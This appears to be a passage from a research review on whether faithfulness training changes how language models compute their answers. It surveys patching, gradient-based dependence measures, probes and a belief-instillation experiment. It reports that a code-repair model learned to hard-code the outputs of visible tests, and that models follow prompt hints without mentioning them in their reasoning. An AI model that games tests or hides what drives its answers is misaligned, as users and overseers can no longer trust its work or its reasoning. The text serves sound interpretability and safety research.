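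Dalton also tried to change the carry by patching. The control experiment used 64 pairs of problems in which swapping the carry should change exactly one digit of the answer. The patch never produced the predicted answer, and it favoured the predicted digit in only 42.2% of cases. Dalton then patched 15 pairs of naturally written traces, which pushed the models slightly towards the predicted digit, with no clear difference between checkpoints. This is exploratory evidence at most, because the control failed and the sample was so small. Two other ways of manipulating the carry also failed, so the experiments could have missed a change in how the model handles carries.

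Blocking the model's attention to parts of its trace was more informative. For the last checkpoint, hiding the sentence that used a carry did little more damage than hiding a random sentence. Also hiding the sentence before it, where the model had worked out the carry, did more damage than hiding a random pair. A step can therefore look unnecessary in a test that removes one step at a time, like LIFT's, because the model can recover that step's content from a neighbouring one.

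*Reason to Rote* (2025) describes another way to compare checkpoints, which is to run a later model and replace some of its activations with those an earlier version produces on the same prompt. This could locate the change made by faithfulness training. If the old activations at some layer bring back the old answer, the training's effect passes through that layer.

### Looking inside models trained for faithfulness

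Olmo's training rewarded correct answers, not faithful reasoning. The main experiments on LIFT and Counterfactual Simulation Training measured text and answers, and few studies have examined the internals of models trained for faithfulness. In one of them, Mendi and Bent used probes and found no change from the faithfulness bonus.

*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (Jia, Benton and Easley, 2026) comes closest to a full internal comparison. Its methods change the reinforcement learning update but not the reward or the example weights. The most successful method, CoT Gradient, adjusts the parameters only through the computation at the reasoning tokens. A wrong answer still affects the update through those tokens, but training can't directly adjust how the model processes the prompt or the answer. This should make it harder for the model to learn to get from the prompt to the answer without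 using the reasoning.

To measure the result, Jia and colleagues compute how sensitive the answer's loss is to each token, written gₜ. They then take the share that falls on the reasoning:

dependence on the reasoning = Σ_reasoning gₜ / Σ_all gₜ

The same share for the prompt measures how much the answer depends directly on the question. In arithmetic problems where a "Stanford professor" guessed the answer and was right 75% of the time, ordinary reinforcement learning taught a 1-billion-parameter model to follow the guess. With CoT Gradient, the answer depended more on the reasoning and less on the prompt, and the model did substantially better when the professor was wrong. Changing the guess in the prompt affected the ordinary model's answers more than changing it in the reasoning trace, and the gap grew during training. For the model trained with CoT Gradient, changing the trace had about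 the same effect as changing the prompt, or a larger one.

In two other experiments, the models kept using the shortcut. A code-repair model learned to hard-code the outputs of the visible tests with or without the new training, but with CoT Gradient it showed this plan in its reasoning far more often. Jia and colleagues also trained a 7-billion-parameter model on mathematics without any hints and then added wrong hints. The model followed them about as often as the ordinary model did, but mentioned them more often in its traces. These results are consistent with a model that still uses the shortcut but now reports it, while the arithmetic result suggests that the model also partly stopped relying on the professor.

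The measures have weaknesses. Shares are added up over tokens, so measured dependence on the reasoning can rise just because the trace is longer. If all tokens mattered equally, a 300-token trace after a 100-token prompt would get a share of about 75%, and a 900-token trace about 90%. In the arithmetic experiment, a trace counts as mentioning the hint if it contains the hinted number, so a model that adopts the professor's number and states it as its answer at the end of the trace would pass without mentioning the professor. Jia and colleagues checked their internal measures against admissions judged by four other models, but they compared only two models, and a measure that ranked them at random would have been right half the time.

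Gautam and colleagues also looked inside models given consistency training, which aims to remove a cue's influence. They identified a direction in the activations associated with the training's effect on sycophancy, and found that the effect travels through the residual stream, the running total that each layer reads from and adds to. This is evidence that the training changes how the model computes its answers. However, *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity* (2026) reports that models can become less responsive to cues without getting better at judging them.

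Training a model on text can be more effective than training its activations directly. Irpan and colleagues found that training on text gave a stronger defence against jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training, although they had expected training the activations to work better.

### What fine-tuning usually changes

Earlier research gives some reason to expect modest internal changes. Jain and colleagues (2023), in *Mechanistically Analyzing the Effects of Fine-Tuning on Procedurally Defined Tasks*, found that fine-tuning often adds a thin "wrapper" of new behaviour over capabilities that remain intact. A capability that seemed lost could return after a little more training. Prakash and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, studied how models keep track of which object is in which box. Fine-tuned models did this better than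 the original but used mostly the same circuit. Dalton cites similar evidence from Venhoff and colleagues (2025), who argued that base models already contain many of the mechanisms that reasoning models use, and that reinforcement learning teaches models to apply them more productively.

A model may already be able to disclose hints before fine-tuning. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) reports that a model which leaves a hint out of one trace often mentions it in another. With 16 sampled traces per question, Gemma-3-4B's disclosure rate for a hint from a professor approached 90%. The rates for two other models stayed below 50%, and sampling more traces hardly increased disclosure of hints hidden in formatting or metadata. If a model already discloses a hint sometimes, training may only need to make it do so more often.

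However, even limited training can change how a model computes its answers. In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) studied image classifiers that had learned shortcuts, such as recognising a bird by its background. Retraining only the last layer on data where the shortcuts didn't work removed much of the classifiers' reliance on them.

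Suppose a classifier's last layer computes 3 × background + 1 × bird, where each feature is +1 for a water bird and −1 for a land bird. For a water bird photographed on land, the score is −3 + 1 = −2, so the classifier gets it wrong. Retraining that layer might change the formula to 0 × background + 2 × bird, which gives +2. A probe on the layers below would find the background as easily as before, because those layers haven't changed. But patching the background feature would no longer change the answer, so the mechanism is new by that test. Restoring the old weights would take very little training.

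Whether training changes the mechanism is therefore a separate question from how deep the change goes. A developer who will use the model as it is mostly needs to know whether the shortcut still selects the answers. If the model will be trained further, the developer also needs to know how easily the shortcut could come back.

Language models trained to resist shortcuts showed a similar pattern. *Feature-Level Debiased Natural Language Understanding* (2022) describes a common method that gives each example the weight 1 − b, where b is the probability that a model relying only on the shortcut assigns to the correct label. If b is 0.9, the example gets a weight of 0.1. *Debiasing Methods in Natural Language Understanding Make Bias More Accessible* (Mendelson and Belinkov, 2021) found that the harder such methods pushed a model towards unbiased predictions, the more easily a probe could extract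 the bias from its representations. A model may need to represent a shortcut in order to discount it, so finding the cue with a probe after faithfulness training is weak evidence that the cue still decides the answer.

### A design that separates rival explanations

An experiment on a different subject shows how to separate what a model learns in training from what it only learns to write. In *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) trained ten models on brief reactions to everyday events, such as a late bus. They generated each set of reactions from one of six beliefs: that one is worthless, unlovable or incapable, or the positive opposite of one of these. The reactions almost never named the belief.

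Three explanations of the training's effect lead to different predictions. If the models had only associated certain words with certain events, their answers to other kinds of questions should change in no particular direction. If they had learned a negative or positive tone, all three beliefs of that tone should become more common. If they had acquired the belief itself, that belief in particular should become more common. Wu and colleagues use "belief" to mean a pattern of responses and make no claim about experience.

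The test questions were of kinds absent from training, such as why an event had happened or what the person would do next. Each had six possible replies, one for each belief. The share of replies that matched the trained belief rose by 14 to 24 percentage points, from 16.7%. If training had changed only the tone, each of the three beliefs with the same tone would have received a third of the choices among them, but the trained belief received 46% to 52%. Models trained on neutral replies to the same events chose each belief less often than models trained on that belief did.

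The researchers then looked for the change inside three of the models. Using only questions of the trained kind, they estimated the direction in which training on a belief had moved the activations, then added this direction to the activations of the untrained model. In the best settings, this reproduced 30% to 60% of the training's effect on the other questions, so a single direction carried part of what the models had learned. The training also changed how the models behaved on factual questions. A model trained on reactions based on the belief of being incapable answered "I don't know" 2.7 to 5.6 times as often as one trained on the opposite belief, on questions that both could answer.

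The evidence that the model acquires a belief is incomplete. When Wu and colleagues subtracted the model's preference for each reply regardless of the situation, the effect in one model fell from about 22 points to 6.1 and was no longer specific to the trained belief. Much of the effect may therefore be a preference for certain kinds of statement. Training on the belief of being unlovable also increased choices of "worthless" more than choices of "unlovable".

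The same design could test models trained to disclose shortcuts. Hase and Potts' results on unfamiliar cues and false admissions give some evidence that the models didn't just learn a stock phrase or a habit of always confessing, but they don't show what changed inside the model. Researchers could estimate the direction in which the training moved the activations and add it to the original model. If the model then confessed equally often whether or not the cue had changed its answer, that direction would represent a habit of writing confessions, and any ability to detect the cue's influence would have to come from something else.
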